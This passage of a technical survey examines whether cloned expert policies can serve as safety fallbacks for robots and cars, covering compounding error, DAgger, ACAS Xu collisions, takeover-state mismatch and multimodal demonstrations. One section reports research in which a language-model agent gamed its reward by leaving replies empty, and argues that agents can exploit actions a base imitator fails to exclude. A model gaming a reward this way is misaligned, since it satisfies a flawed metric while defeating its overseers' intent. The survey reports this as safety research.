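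Their main theorem concerns systems that seem forgiving. The effect of a disturbance fades exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when there is no control at all. Even so, there are systems of this kind in which the clone's error in operation is at least

C · min(1.05ᵀ · εₙ, 1/(ML²)).

Here εₙ is an error that a suitable method can achieve in the expert's states, C is a constant, and L and M limit how sharply the clone's actions can vary with the state. The factor 1.05ᵀ is 1.6 after ten steps, 3.4 after 25 and about 130 after 100. The theorem applies to clones whose average action depends smoothly on the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It holds for any method of training such a clone from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning.

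Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the source of this growth with a one-variable example. Let x be the deviation from the expert's path and u the clone's correction. The next deviation is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, and the recordings contain no evidence of which, because the expert never deviated. A clone that applies u = −1.1x removes the deviation in the first system but multiplies its size by 2.2 in the second. No correction proportional to x keeps the growth below a factor of 1.1 per step in both systems, and a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to about 11 over 25 steps.

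Deviations in this example grow unless something corrects them, but the full proof uses pairs of systems that would settle down without control. The clone also has to copy the expert's visible actions, which cancels an effect that kept one of the systems stable. When the researchers trained a network on such a system, its error on recordings held out from training fell as training went on, but it deviated more when it ran the system. Random actions worked better than every learned policy they tested, because the system was stable when left alone.

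If the system is unstable without control and has enough state variables, the factor becomes 2ᵀ, or about 1,000 after ten steps, until the error reaches a fixed limit. No method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid this in every such system, whatever kind of policy it produces.

These theorems describe the hardest systems, and a particular robot may be much easier to control. Foster and colleagues' walker also had continuous actions, and its clones did not get worse as runs got longer. The theorems also assume that the learner does not know how the system responds to actions. A designer with an accurate model of those responses could reject every clone that fails to stabilize the system, and a shield that simulates its fallback already needs such a model. A clone that handles unfamiliar objects using camera images has no comparable protection.

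### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two ways to prevent copying errors from growing exponentially. The simpler is *action chunking*, in which the clone outputs a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before the clone sees the state again. If the system is stable by itself, deviations fade during each chunk, and the clone has fewer opportunities to amplify them with a wrong correction.

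For systems that are stable without feedback, the total squared deviation is provably at most a constant times the clone's error on expert data, however long the task lasts. This bound requires action chunks longer than a minimum length, which grows only logarithmically with the system's stability constants. The clone must also stabilize the model of the system that its predicted actions imply, though that model need not resemble the real system.

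A robot arm can meet the stability condition if the clone outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. In a simulated tool-hanging task, success rose sharply when the robot executed somewhat longer chunks. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first action did not have the same benefit. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that lacks this kind of stability. A car whose clone sets the steering wheel directly would also fail the condition, because a small error in heading carries the car further from its path even after the wheel is straight.

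Shields that store a plan already work in a similar way, since they replay its commands without querying the clone again. This prevents the clone from amplifying small disturbances in a stable system, but in an unstable system nothing corrects the disturbances unless the plan includes a feedback controller.

The other method changes the recordings. While the expert controls the system, a computer adds random noise to each command before executing it, but stores the command the expert intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert returns. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing these runs with undisturbed ones. With equal shares, the squared deviation is at most proportional to

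(T/σ²) × the clone's squared error on the mixed recordings,

where σ is the size of the noise. Growth with T is then linear instead of exponential, even if the system is unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues have a related result for recordings that are naturally spread out around the expert's path.

In HalfCheetah, where each action ranges from −1 to 1, adding noise of about 0.4 during recording improved the clone when the stored commands left out the noise but ruined it when they included it. Training only on disturbed runs is also a problem, because the clone never learns exactly what the expert does on the undisturbed path.

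This method suits a fallback better than chunking when the system needs constant correction. It requires noise small enough for the expert to recover from, and both the expert's actions and the system's motion must vary smoothly. The motion is not smooth when, for example, a plug suddenly catches on the rim of a socket. Because the noise is small, the clone learns to stay near a recorded recovery, not to handle a completely different emergency.

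### Asking the expert about the clone's own states

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects corrections in the states the clone actually reaches:

1. Train a clone on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the clone control the system and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new clone and repeat.

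If the clone tends to brake three steps late, the next dataset contains examples of cars 29 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, each labeled with the expert's choice to brake. Ross and Bagnell had earlier proposed related methods that gradually move control from the expert to the clone over several rounds, and tested them on the racing game Super Tux Kart and on Mario Bros.

Foster and colleagues give DAgger's standard guarantee as proportional to μT/n, whereas the classic analysis of cloning gives RT/n. The *recoverability* μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with little loss, μ is small and DAgger needs much less data.

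This advantage disappears in the emergencies that shields are meant to handle. At the last braking point, one step without braking makes a crash unavoidable, so μ = 1, the same as R. Intervening earlier gives the clone time to correct a mistake but does not improve the formal bound, because μ is a maximum over all states. Foster and colleagues also prove that if some candidate policy matches the expert and the network shares its weights across steps, no method of questioning the expert beats ordinary cloning on every problem. They still expect such methods to help in practice, especially when correcting a mistake is easier to learn than avoiding it.

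Labels are hard to collect near failure. If ordinary driving includes one emergency stop per hour, collecting 1,000 examples takes 1,000 hours with the clone driving. Staging emergencies is quicker, but the clone has to stay in control long enough to make its own mistakes, so every trial brings the car close to a collision. Each retrained clone may make different mistakes, which require more trials. With noisy demonstrations, the expert stays in control and the data can be collected in a single round. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger.

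Expert labels are much easier to get if the expert is a program and the emergencies are simulated. *Safety Meets Speed* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a slow predictive controller to label the states that a faster one visits. The paper's network learns to estimate future costs instead of copying actions, but a designer could label states for a cloned fallback in the same way.

### Networks that copied a collision-avoidance table

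The ACAS Xu networks, the fallback in the F-16 experiments, avoid several of these difficulties because the table they imitate always gives the same advice in the same state and can label as many states as developers want. Developers copied the table to save memory. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, while the 45 networks that approximate it need about 3 MB.

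Once a second, one of the networks receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and both speeds. It then advises no turn, or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The choice of network depends on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same altitude.

Researchers had mostly verified single outputs, for example that a network orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This does not show what happens after a minute of successive turns. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analyzed complete encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

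Their method works backwards from a collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally at the same altitude. They divided all such states into about 1.3 million groups. For each group, a program calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then runs the networks to find which of those states would have produced the required advice. It repeats this until no possible predecessors remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range. The program rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of network runs finite. If it finds a path to a collision, the researchers replay the encounter without rounding.

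The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 ft/s, and the slower aircraft, flying at 114 ft/s, was already moving away from the intruder's path. For 54 seconds the network's advice was to turn right, which turned the aircraft almost 90 degrees and sent it back into that path. The two ended up 254 ft apart, a collision that would not have happened without the advice.

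Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the aircraft using it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It applies to the original networks only if the aircraft rounds its measurements the same way before using them. They found a collision with the original networks at 964 ft/s, just below the proven range. They also proved the rounded version safe for one pair of fixed speeds, 200 ft/s for the aircraft and 185 ft/s for the intruder.

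Random testing would rarely have found these failures. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average, or one in about 88,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were getting closer vertically, the average was 0.07 collisions, or one in about 21 million encounters. In 150 million level encounters, the fastest aircraft to collide while following the advice was flying at 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s. The simulations drew speeds and angles uniformly, so these rates do not predict collision rates in real traffic.

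### Which failures come from copying?

The collisions Bak and Tran found show that the networks are unsafe. But they did not test the table, which might have given the same advice, so the collisions alone don't show that copying caused the problem. Some of the cases still offer clues about the cause.

The most likely copying failure involves an intruder crossing directly behind the aircraft. As it crosses, the angle describing its position jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the physical situation hardly changes. In one encounter, the network switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn at exactly this point, a few seconds before the collision. The jump comes from how the network's input is encoded, so a good copy should produce almost the same output on both sides of it.

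In another case, the network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have prevented this, which would be a fault in the system's design rather than in the copying. But the late start cannot be the whole explanation, because under their own assumptions a sharp left turn from the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 6,000 ft apart. The network ordered a gentle right turn instead. Both here and in the case of the aircraft that turned back into danger, we would need to check the table's advice to know whether the network had copied a bad choice or made a new one.

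*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that networks matched the table's advice only 57% to 70% of the time in states that require an avoidance maneuver. A gentle left turn instead of a sharp one counts as a disagreement, so many of these errors may be harmless. Still, with an error rate of 30%, the bound εT exceeds 1 after four steps and no longer limits the probability of a collision.

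This is not compounding error in the usual sense, because the table can supply training examples throughout the system's operating range. More likely, networks about a thousandth of the table's size cannot represent it exactly. In that case, Foster and colleagues' fourth condition fails, and more examples or rounds of DAgger would not remove the remaining errors.

One remedy, called a *Safety Net*, is to keep the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. Before using the network, a program checks whether the current state lies in one of these stored regions and, if so, uses the table's advice instead. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) treats the table as the formal specification, so a complete Safety Net meets it by giving the table's advice in every case. In an earlier version for horizontal maneuvers, the stored entries took up less memory than the network, so storing the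 corrections did not cancel the memory savings.

A Safety Net removes copying errors but preserves any mistakes in the table, so the combined system still needs an analysis of complete encounters. Bak and Tran's method could provide one, since it only has to run the controller, whatever its internal workings. A Safety Net also requires the expert's answer for every state in advance, which developers can get from a table but not from a few hundred human demonstrations.

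## Which states does the fallback meet?

Human demonstrations cover only the states the demonstrators reached, but a shield mostly calls its fallback after the task policy has come close to failure. Competent experts seldom get that close, so a cloned fallback mostly has to act in states missing from its training data. This mismatch grows as the experts get better, because they have fewer near misses, and as the shield gets more permissive, because it hands control to the fallback later.

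### A cloned driver at the last braking point

Suppose the recorded drivers all braked gently, at 3 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 20²/(2×3) = 66.7 m, so they began to brake about 67 m from the obstacle. A clone learns to do the same, with almost no error on held-out recordings. Its designer installs it in the shield built for the hard-braking rule, whose monitor intervenes 25 m from the obstacle. If the clone brakes at 3 m/s², as the drivers always did, the car hits the obstacle at

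√(20² − 2×3×25) = √250 ≈ 15.8 m/s.

The clone might also do something else, because the recordings do not determine what it should do at 25 m. The rules "brake at 3 m/s²" and "brake at v²/(2d)", where v is the speed and d the distance to the obstacle, give the same action on every recorded stop. At 67 m and 20 m/s, for example, both give 3 m/s². But at 25 m and 20 m/s, the second rule gives 8 m/s², which stops the car in time, while the first rule leads to a crash. A network could learn either rule with zero test error.

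Recordings from more varied drivers would help a little. A recording of a driver who started at 50 m and braked at 4 m/s² would fit v²/(2d) and contradict the constant rule, but it would also fit a clone that never brakes harder than 4 m/s².

The designer could instead make the monitor call the clone earlier. If the clone takes over at 50 m, the car still crashes at 10 m/s. It has to take over at about 67 m for the car to stop in time. A shield that simulates the clone's stop before relying on it would find this distance. The task policy then has to be as cautious as the recorded drivers. If a bend hides everything more than 40 m ahead, the shield has to limit the car to about 15.5 m/s, whereas the hard-braking rule would allow about 25.3 m/s.

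### Weighting the error by where takeovers happen

Let e(s) be the probability that the clone acts wrongly in state s. Let p_E(s) be the share of the experts' recorded steps spent in s, and p_T(s) the share of takeover steps spent there. The usual test estimates the clone's error in the experts' states,

ε = Σ p_E(s) e(s).

The shield's safety depends on the error during takeovers. If the experts visited every state that occurs in takeovers, it equals

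Σ p_T(s) e(s) = Σ p_E(s) · [p_T(s)/p_E(s)] · e(s).

The fraction in brackets is the *density ratio*. Suppose emergencies make up 0.1% of the recordings but half of all takeover steps. The ratio for emergencies is then 500. If the clone is wrong in 20% of emergency steps and 0.01% of ordinary ones, its test error is about 0.0003, but its error during takeovers is about 0.10.

If the ratio never exceeds C, the takeover error is at most Cε. For states the experts never visited, the ratio is infinite, and the clone's mistakes there have no effect on ε at all. Let q be the share of takeover steps spent in such states, and let C now be the largest ratio among the remaining states. The most that can be said in general is

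takeover error ≤ Cε + q.

No recorded driver visited any of the states in the car's takeover at 25 m, so q = 1 and the bound gives no guarantee, however small ε is.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) use the density ratio to classify imitation problems. If the network can match the expert exactly, ordinary cloning is enough. If it can't, but the ratio is finite, the clone falls further short of the expert as C grows, and a simulator can help identify which recorded states should get more weight in training. If the ratio is infinite, then in the worst case only further access to the expert helps.

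Their analysis assumes that the clone and the expert start in the same states, but the fallback takes over in whatever state the task policy has reached. Even a clone with zero error on the recordings may therefore fail, as the constant braking rule does.

Spencer and colleagues also describe how a clone can learn to repeat its previous action, which could be especially harmful in a fallback. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a clone that receives its previous action as an input can score well by repeating it. During a takeover, the previous action came from the task policy, which may have been accelerating towards the obstacle, and a clone that repeats it would keep accelerating. The previous action can't always be left out of the inputs, because a controller may need it to move smoothly.

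### Telling a robot to stop halfway

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested takeovers directly with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The original model could perform simulated tabletop tasks, and the researchers used several methods to train versions that would no longer perform a particular task. They then let the original policy begin the forbidden task and switched control to a retrained version partway through. The early takeover came ten control steps after the original policy first commanded the gripper to close, and the later one came halfway between that point and completion.

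A fallback trained to return the arm to its home position never turned on a stove when it controlled the robot from the start, but it did so in 97.5% of early takeovers and all later ones. Its training examples had interrupted the stove task earlier than the test did. On tasks that involved placing an object, the training interruptions came later, and it rarely finished the task after a takeover. The selection effect predicts this pattern, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

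Leaving the task unfinished was also sometimes unsafe. When the same version took over halfway through placing a wine bottle on a rack, an object dropped or fell in 65% of trials.

Liu and colleagues' own method, *State-Aware Fallback Imitation* (SAFI), trains the network on an explicit action for every stage of the forbidden task. In recordings of the task, SAFI replaces each arm command with "do not move" and keeps the gripper open or closed as it was. The network learns these holding actions together with the original actions for the permitted tasks. After takeovers, the original policy completed the forbidden tasks 99.7% of the time and the SAFI version 1.3% of the time, with no recorded drops or falls. Success on the permitted tasks stayed between 93% and 97%.

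The most informative experiment varied only the source of the holding examples. The table shows how often the robot still completed the forbidden task after a takeover.

| Source of holding examples | Placing a bowl on a plate | Placing groceries in a basket |
|---|---|---|
| Only before the gripper first closes | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| The same number, spread along the whole path | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Only after the gripper first closes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
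| All examples | 3.4% | 0.3% |

All four versions stopped the robot when they controlled it from the start, so a test from normal starting positions would have missed a failure rate of almost 100%. The difference between the first two rows must come from which states the data covered, because the amount of data cannot explain it.

The low completion rate applies to a favorable set of tasks. Liu and colleagues included a task only if a script that held the robot still also prevented its completion without causing an accident. This rule excludes situations such as a jammed plug. They worked in simulation and trained with a single random seed. Even on the chosen tasks, the clone did not always hold still. When it had to stop moving a bowl that started between a plate and a small dish, it completed the task in 27.5% of the later takeovers. Doubling the observation time raised the completion rate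 to 37.5%, while the share of trials in which the gripper still touched the bowl at the end fell from 72.5% to 32.5%.

### Recording recoveries

SAFI can easily cover the whole path because the action to copy is always the same. When the right response depends on the situation, someone has to demonstrate it in states near failure, as SEVI's operators did. More recordings of success are a poor substitute. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on 50 successful demonstrations of each of four tabletop tasks. It succeeded in 37.5% of trials from normal starting positions and in none from failure states. Adding 300 recordings of people doing each task successfully by hand raised the success rate from normal starting positions to 45%, but the robot still failed every trial from failure states.

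Recoveries are slow to record on a robot because an operator has to create each failure, check it, correct it by remote control and reset the scene. People demonstrating with their own hands produced more than ten times as many usable recoveries per hour. A robot gripper can't copy a hand's movements exactly, so Ge and colleagues transfer only the timing and size of each correction. Their method still needs some recoveries recorded on the robot. For cases where real failures would be dangerous, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes a way to generate synthetic ones by altering successful demonstrations with a learned model of the world and filtering out physically implausible results.

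Even a large collection of recoveries may not help much. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saved more than 2,000 failures that robot policies had caused in simulation, then restarted policies from those states. One policy averaged 97% success from ordinary starting positions and 23% from the failures. Four people recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 other failures, but training on them raised the average only to 25%. The benchmark covers 130 tasks, so the training data included about three failures per task. The policy could often retry a failed grasp but could seldom clear away an object that blocked the task. The test is also harder than a fallback's job, since the policy had to finish the task rather than just avoid harm.

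Recoveries seem to help more when they start in states that the policy reaches. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) saved the simulator's state when its policy failed, then used short programs to generate recoveries from there. On a task that involved turning on a radio, success rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. The benefit appeared greatest for undertrained policies, and further ordinary training closed most of the gap.

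The equivalent for a shield would be to save the states in which the monitor intervenes and ask experts to recover from them. If the task policy later learns to approach obstacles differently, for example while turning, the designer has to collect new recoveries.

### Why noise does not reach far enough

Adding noise to an expert's commands limits copying errors but covers only states near the expert's usual path. For a car to get from a normal stop to 25 m at 20 m/s, the noise would have to cancel the driver's braking for about 21 steps in a row. If each command has independent noise of typical size 1 m/s², the average noise over 21 steps is typically about 0.2 m/s². The average would have to be 3 m/s² even if the driver did not respond by braking harder, so in practice this would never happen.

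Larger noise, or noise that pushes in one direction for several seconds, would get there, but this amounts to staging an emergency.

### Training for a lost sensor

Designers can do better when they know in advance what will go wrong. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to keep walking when its depth camera stops giving useful images. A teacher network first learned to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, using an exact map of the ground. On ordinary terrain, the researchers randomly hid the map so that the teacher also learned to walk using only data about the robot's joints and motion.

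A student network with a simulated depth camera then learned to imitate the teacher in the states the student reached. Whenever the researchers corrupted its images, the student had to copy the actions the teacher took without the map. A separate output, the gate, learned to detect corrupted images and keep them from affecting the robot's actions. The student's blind walking is thus a fallback cloned from the teacher, which could demonstrate the right action in every simulated state.

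Under strong image corruption, the robot crossed five kinds of ordinary terrain in 95% to 100% of simulated trials. Without the gate, it succeeded in 73% to 96%. When the teacher had never trained without its map, the robot failed every trial on all five terrains. Training in the relevant states therefore mattered more than detecting them.

The robot was less reliable under new kinds of corruption. The gate missed 3.1% of corrupted steps of the kinds used in training, but 24% of steps with unfamiliar stripes or reflections. In tests on a real robot, the worst results came from strong motion blur, which the gate was not trained on. On stairs, the robot succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s.

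Some situations have no blind fallback to learn. The researchers did not hide the map on terrain with gaps and high platforms, because a robot must see a gap to time its jump. If the camera fails just before a jump, the robot has no trained response.

### Handing over to a person

A human operator can respond to situations missing from the training data. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes a monitor that decides when a two-armed robot needs an operator. The monitor searches recordings of successful work for similar camera images, then checks whether the robot's proposed movements resemble the recorded ones. If either match is poor in two consecutive checks, the operator takes control. The policy gets control back once its proposed movements match successful recordings again.

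The monitor called the operator in all ten trials in which the researchers moved a box by 5 cm. It raised no false alarms in ten normal trials, whereas two earlier methods raised them in eight or nine out of ten. Ten detections out of ten are still compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%.

The operator's corrections also made good training data. After two rounds, with about two minutes of corrections per task, average success across seven tasks rose from 31% to 80%. Nearly eight minutes of additional full demonstrations raised it only to 56%. This is the best evidence here for collecting examples where the policy gets into trouble, though it measures unaided success from normal starting positions, not the safety of a takeover.

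Tang and Zhi counted a handover as valid if it came no more than three seconds after the robot missed its grasp. That delay is acceptable when the object is a stationary box, but a car at 20 m/s travels 60 m in that time. Handing over to a person therefore works best when the robot can wait safely, in which case waiting is already a usable fallback.

### When one image misleads everything

A shield seems to provide two chances to avoid a crash, because the task policy has to make a mistake and the shield has to fail to correct it. Suppose that the task policy, the monitor and the clone each overlook an obstacle in 1% of approaches. A crash requires the task policy to overlook it and at least one of the other two to do the same. If these failures are independent, the probability is

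0.01 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.0002.

If the same glare on the camera causes all three failures, the probability is 0.01, which is 50 times as high and no better than having no shield.

Shared failures are likely when all three networks use the same camera and were trained on similar recordings. For example, low sun might cause the task policy to miss a stationary truck and keep driving. The monitor misses the truck too, so it does not intervene. Even if it did, the clone would also miss the truck and hold its speed. This differs from the selection effect, in which the monitor detects the danger but hands control to a clone that has no training data from such states.

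Relying on the clone's own estimate of its confidence can make matters worse. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied clones that output an average action and a variance, which should be large when the clone is uncertain. On a task in which a robot hand opens a door, the variance fell almost to zero away from the recorded paths. Training adjusts the variance only to fit the recorded actions, so nothing makes it grow elsewhere. A monitor that used this variance to measure confidence would rely on the clone most in the states its training data covers least. Rudner and colleagues avoided the problem with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases with distance from its data.

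A separately trained measure of uncertainty can fail too. SEVI's monitor, for example, flagged fewer unsafe runs in unfamiliar scenes. In *GURU*, a description of their company's automation system, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) conclude that a learned model's confidence is useful evidence but cannot replace an independent check. They cite the nuclear industry, where the established defense against faults shared by identical copies of a program is to use components of different design.

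For the car, this could mean a monitor that measures distance by radar. Radar would still detect the truck in low sun and trigger a takeover, but a clone that relies on the camera might then do nothing. The fallback also needs a source of information that the glare does not affect. PROOF provides one, since its blind walking does not use the camera. However, its gate still has to detect from the camera's images that they are unusable, and it missed 24% of the unfamiliar corruptions.

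### What an imitator should believe in a new situation

A careful imitator would at least recognize that it does not know what the expert would do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an ideal version, a *Bayesian imitator*. This imitator weights many hypotheses about how the expert behaves by their simplicity and how well they fit the recordings, then averages their predictions using those weights.

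Such an imitator cannot rule out actions that the expert would never take. Every hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then makes different ones. Recordings from before the event fit both equally well, so adding more of them never changes the twin's weight relative to the original. If the twin takes 10 more bits to write as a computer program, its weight is at least 1/1,024 of the original's. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore has to give the twin's action some probability.

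The two braking rules are twins of this kind. If the imitator scores them as equally simple, it gives each a weight of one half, however many gentle stops are in its data. At 25 m it therefore brakes too gently with probability one half, even if every recorded driver would have braked hard.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about KL regularization, not shields. In KL regularization, developers train an agent for reward but penalize it for departing from a base policy, often an imitator. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the base policy's. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple unprecedented event, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward at a small total penalty, however safe the expert was. This is dangerous when the reward is flawed, because the agent can search for bad actions that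 the imitator failed to rule out.

In an experiment, they trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive replies from a simulated student. The agent learned to leave most of its turns empty, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score. This was unlike the human conversations the base model had learned from, yet the agent stayed within its penalty limit. They regard this as support for parts of their argument, not as a direct test of the theorem.

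A cloned fallback takes such actions only with the probability it assigns them, and does not search for them. A closer parallel would be a monitor like EGPO's, which accepts any action that the expert is likely enough to take. If an imitator replaced the expert, a task policy could learn to seek out such actions wherever the imitator gives them a probability above the threshold. The theorem does not cover this case, but the reason for concern is the same.

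Their proposed alternative is an imitator that can ask for help. It keeps only the hypotheses with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of asking. In an ordinary stop, both braking rules prescribe 3 m/s², so the imitator acts. At 25 m, one prescribes 3 m/s² and the other 8 m/s², so every action gets probability zero from at least one rule and the imitator always asks.

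If the designer sets the cutoff for hypotheses low enough, the true description of the expert is very likely to remain among them. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the expert would. Requests for help also become rarer, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite, but there can still be many. If the probability fell as 1/√t, for example, the imitator would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps.

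Nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of networks might stand in for the hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities. Several clones trained on the same gentle stops might all learn to brake at 3 m/s². They would then choose the same braking at 25 m, and none would trigger a request for help.

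## What does the clone learn when experts disagree?

Experts may act differently even in states that the recordings cover well. They may choose different maneuvers that are all safe, or some may be less skilled than others. A single expert can also act differently from one recording to the next, or react to something the clone's sensors don't register. All these causes produce similar states paired with different actions in the data, but they need different remedies.

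### Two safe maneuvers with an unsafe average

A car is travelling at 20 m/s, 24 m from an obstacle. It needs 25 m to stop, so it has to swerve, and it clears the obstacle if it turns at least 6° to either side. Half of the recorded drivers turned 10° left and half turned 10° right. If the clone turns by a degrees, counting right as positive, its average squared error is

½(a + 10)² + ½(a − 10)² = a² + 100.

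The error is smallest at a = 0, which sends the car straight into the obstacle. It is 100 there and 200 for either of the turns the drivers made. More recordings of the same kind would not help.

Averaging fails because the set of safe turns is not *convex*, meaning that a turn between two safe turns can be unsafe. Averaging works for braking alone, because if 7 m/s² and 8 m/s² would both stop the car in time, so would 7.5 m/s². But it fails again when some drivers brake and others swerve. From 26 m, half might brake at 8 m/s² and half might turn 10° at constant speed. The average action is to brake at 4 m/s² and turn 5°, so the car neither stops in time nor gets past.

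A lopsided dataset is safer than a balanced one. If four-fifths of the drivers went left, the average would be 6° left, just enough to clear the obstacle.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with between two and 16 valid routes. A clone trained to output a single path averaged the valid routes into an invalid one on all four tasks and never succeeded. This type of clone also failed every trial on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. A runtime check would reject such a plan, but the shield would then have no swerve to fall back on.

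The problem would rarely show up on ordinary benchmarks. Datres and colleagues estimated that five standard robot datasets contain only 1.0 to 1.2 distinct courses of action per state on average. Clones that output a single action did about as well on these datasets as more elaborate models.

### Models that keep the options apart

A network can avoid averaging by outputting a probability distribution with several peaks. A *mixture model* adds up several bell curves,

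p(a|s) = Σₖ wₖ N(a; μₖ, σₖ²),

where the network computes each curve's weight wₖ, center μₖ and width σₖ from the state s. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded actions. For the swerving drivers, this gives two equally weighted curves centered at −10° and 10°. If each has a width of 1°, the clone almost never turns by less than 6°. With only one curve, the best fit has its center at 0° and a width of 10°, and about 45% of the turns drawn from it would hit the obstacle.

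Diffusion policies use random noise to choose between peaks. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) explains that training adds noise to the expert's actions and teaches a network to estimate that noise. When run, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, so different starting noise can lead to different valid actions. Flow matching, a related method, has the same ability. *MARS Policy* (2026) attributes this to the method's random start, because the network's own estimates are still averages.

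These models can still produce actions between the peaks. Suppose the starting noise is one number from a standard normal distribution, and the turn goes from −10° to 10° as the noise passes through zero, at a rate of 100° per unit. The car hits the obstacle when the noise is within 0.06 of zero, which happens in 4.8% of draws. A steeper network would crash less often, but common methods for keeping networks stable limit how steep they can be. Datres and colleagues found that, on their two tasks with 16 routes, generative policies reproduced nearly every route but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of runs.

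A fallback doesn't have to reproduce every route, because one that works is enough. In the tissue experiment, one model had narrowed to a single grasp during training and still succeeded 85% of the time.

Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, trained clones on 96 demonstrations of a simulated robot passing six obstacles. The robot always started from the same position, and the demonstrations covered 24 routes. They trained each type of clone six times with different random seeds. Clones that output a single action averaged 67% success, with a standard deviation of 51 percentage points. Those figures are almost exactly what would result if four of the six networks always succeeded and two never did, which is plausible because a deterministic clone repeats the same path from the same start. Diffusion policies that received the last five states succeeded 90% to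 95% of the time, with little variation between seeds. If every takeover began in one known state, a designer would do better to test several deterministic clones and keep one that works. But real takeovers begin in many states, and a deterministic clone may average the experts' conflicting actions in some of them.

### Choosing a side and staying on it

Without the earlier states, Jia and colleagues' diffusion policy succeeded only 64% of the time. A policy that draws a new action at every step can switch sides. If the swerving car's clone chose left or right at random at each of the 12 steps before the obstacle, most of the turns would cancel out. The car would get past only if at least ten turns went the same way, which has a probability of about 4%. This is the worst case, because once the car is clearly to one side, most of the recordings there come from drivers who chose that side.

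Switching is more persistent when the expert's actions depend on the past. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies that saw only the last two camera frames. Each policy chose actions in chunks of one to 15, which the robot carried out before looking again. When the policies learned from human demonstrations, success on four simulated tasks was highest with several actions per chunk. When they learned from an automated expert that used only what the policy could see, success was highest with one action per chunk.

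On a furniture-assembly task, the researchers then gave the automated expert some human-like habits, including pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up a part. Carrying out several actions at a time became better again. A policy that sees only two frames can't tell how long it has been pausing, so some robots kept aligning the part without inserting it. Three rounds of 40 corrections did not eliminate this problem, because the corrections contained the same habits. In a simulated kitchen, a robot approaching a light switch abruptly turned towards a knob and collided.

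More memory did help on a real task of tipping a single pill out of a bottle. A policy that saw two frames and carried out two actions at a time succeeded in 50% of trials. Success rose to 75% when the policy carried out eight actions at a time, and to 90% when it instead saw eight frames and still carried out two actions at a time. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 75% and 90% could be chance.

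Both remedies have drawbacks in a fallback policy. If the clone carries out eight actions without new observations, at ten steps per second, a car at 20 m/s travels 16 m in that time. A clone with more memory starts a takeover with frames of the task policy's driving, which may be unlike anything the experts did. A shield that stores a tested plan switches sides only if the new plan passes the shield's check.

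### Experts of unequal skill

*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between demonstrators who differ in skill and those who are equally good but act differently. Ordinary cloning weights all of them by how much data each contributed.

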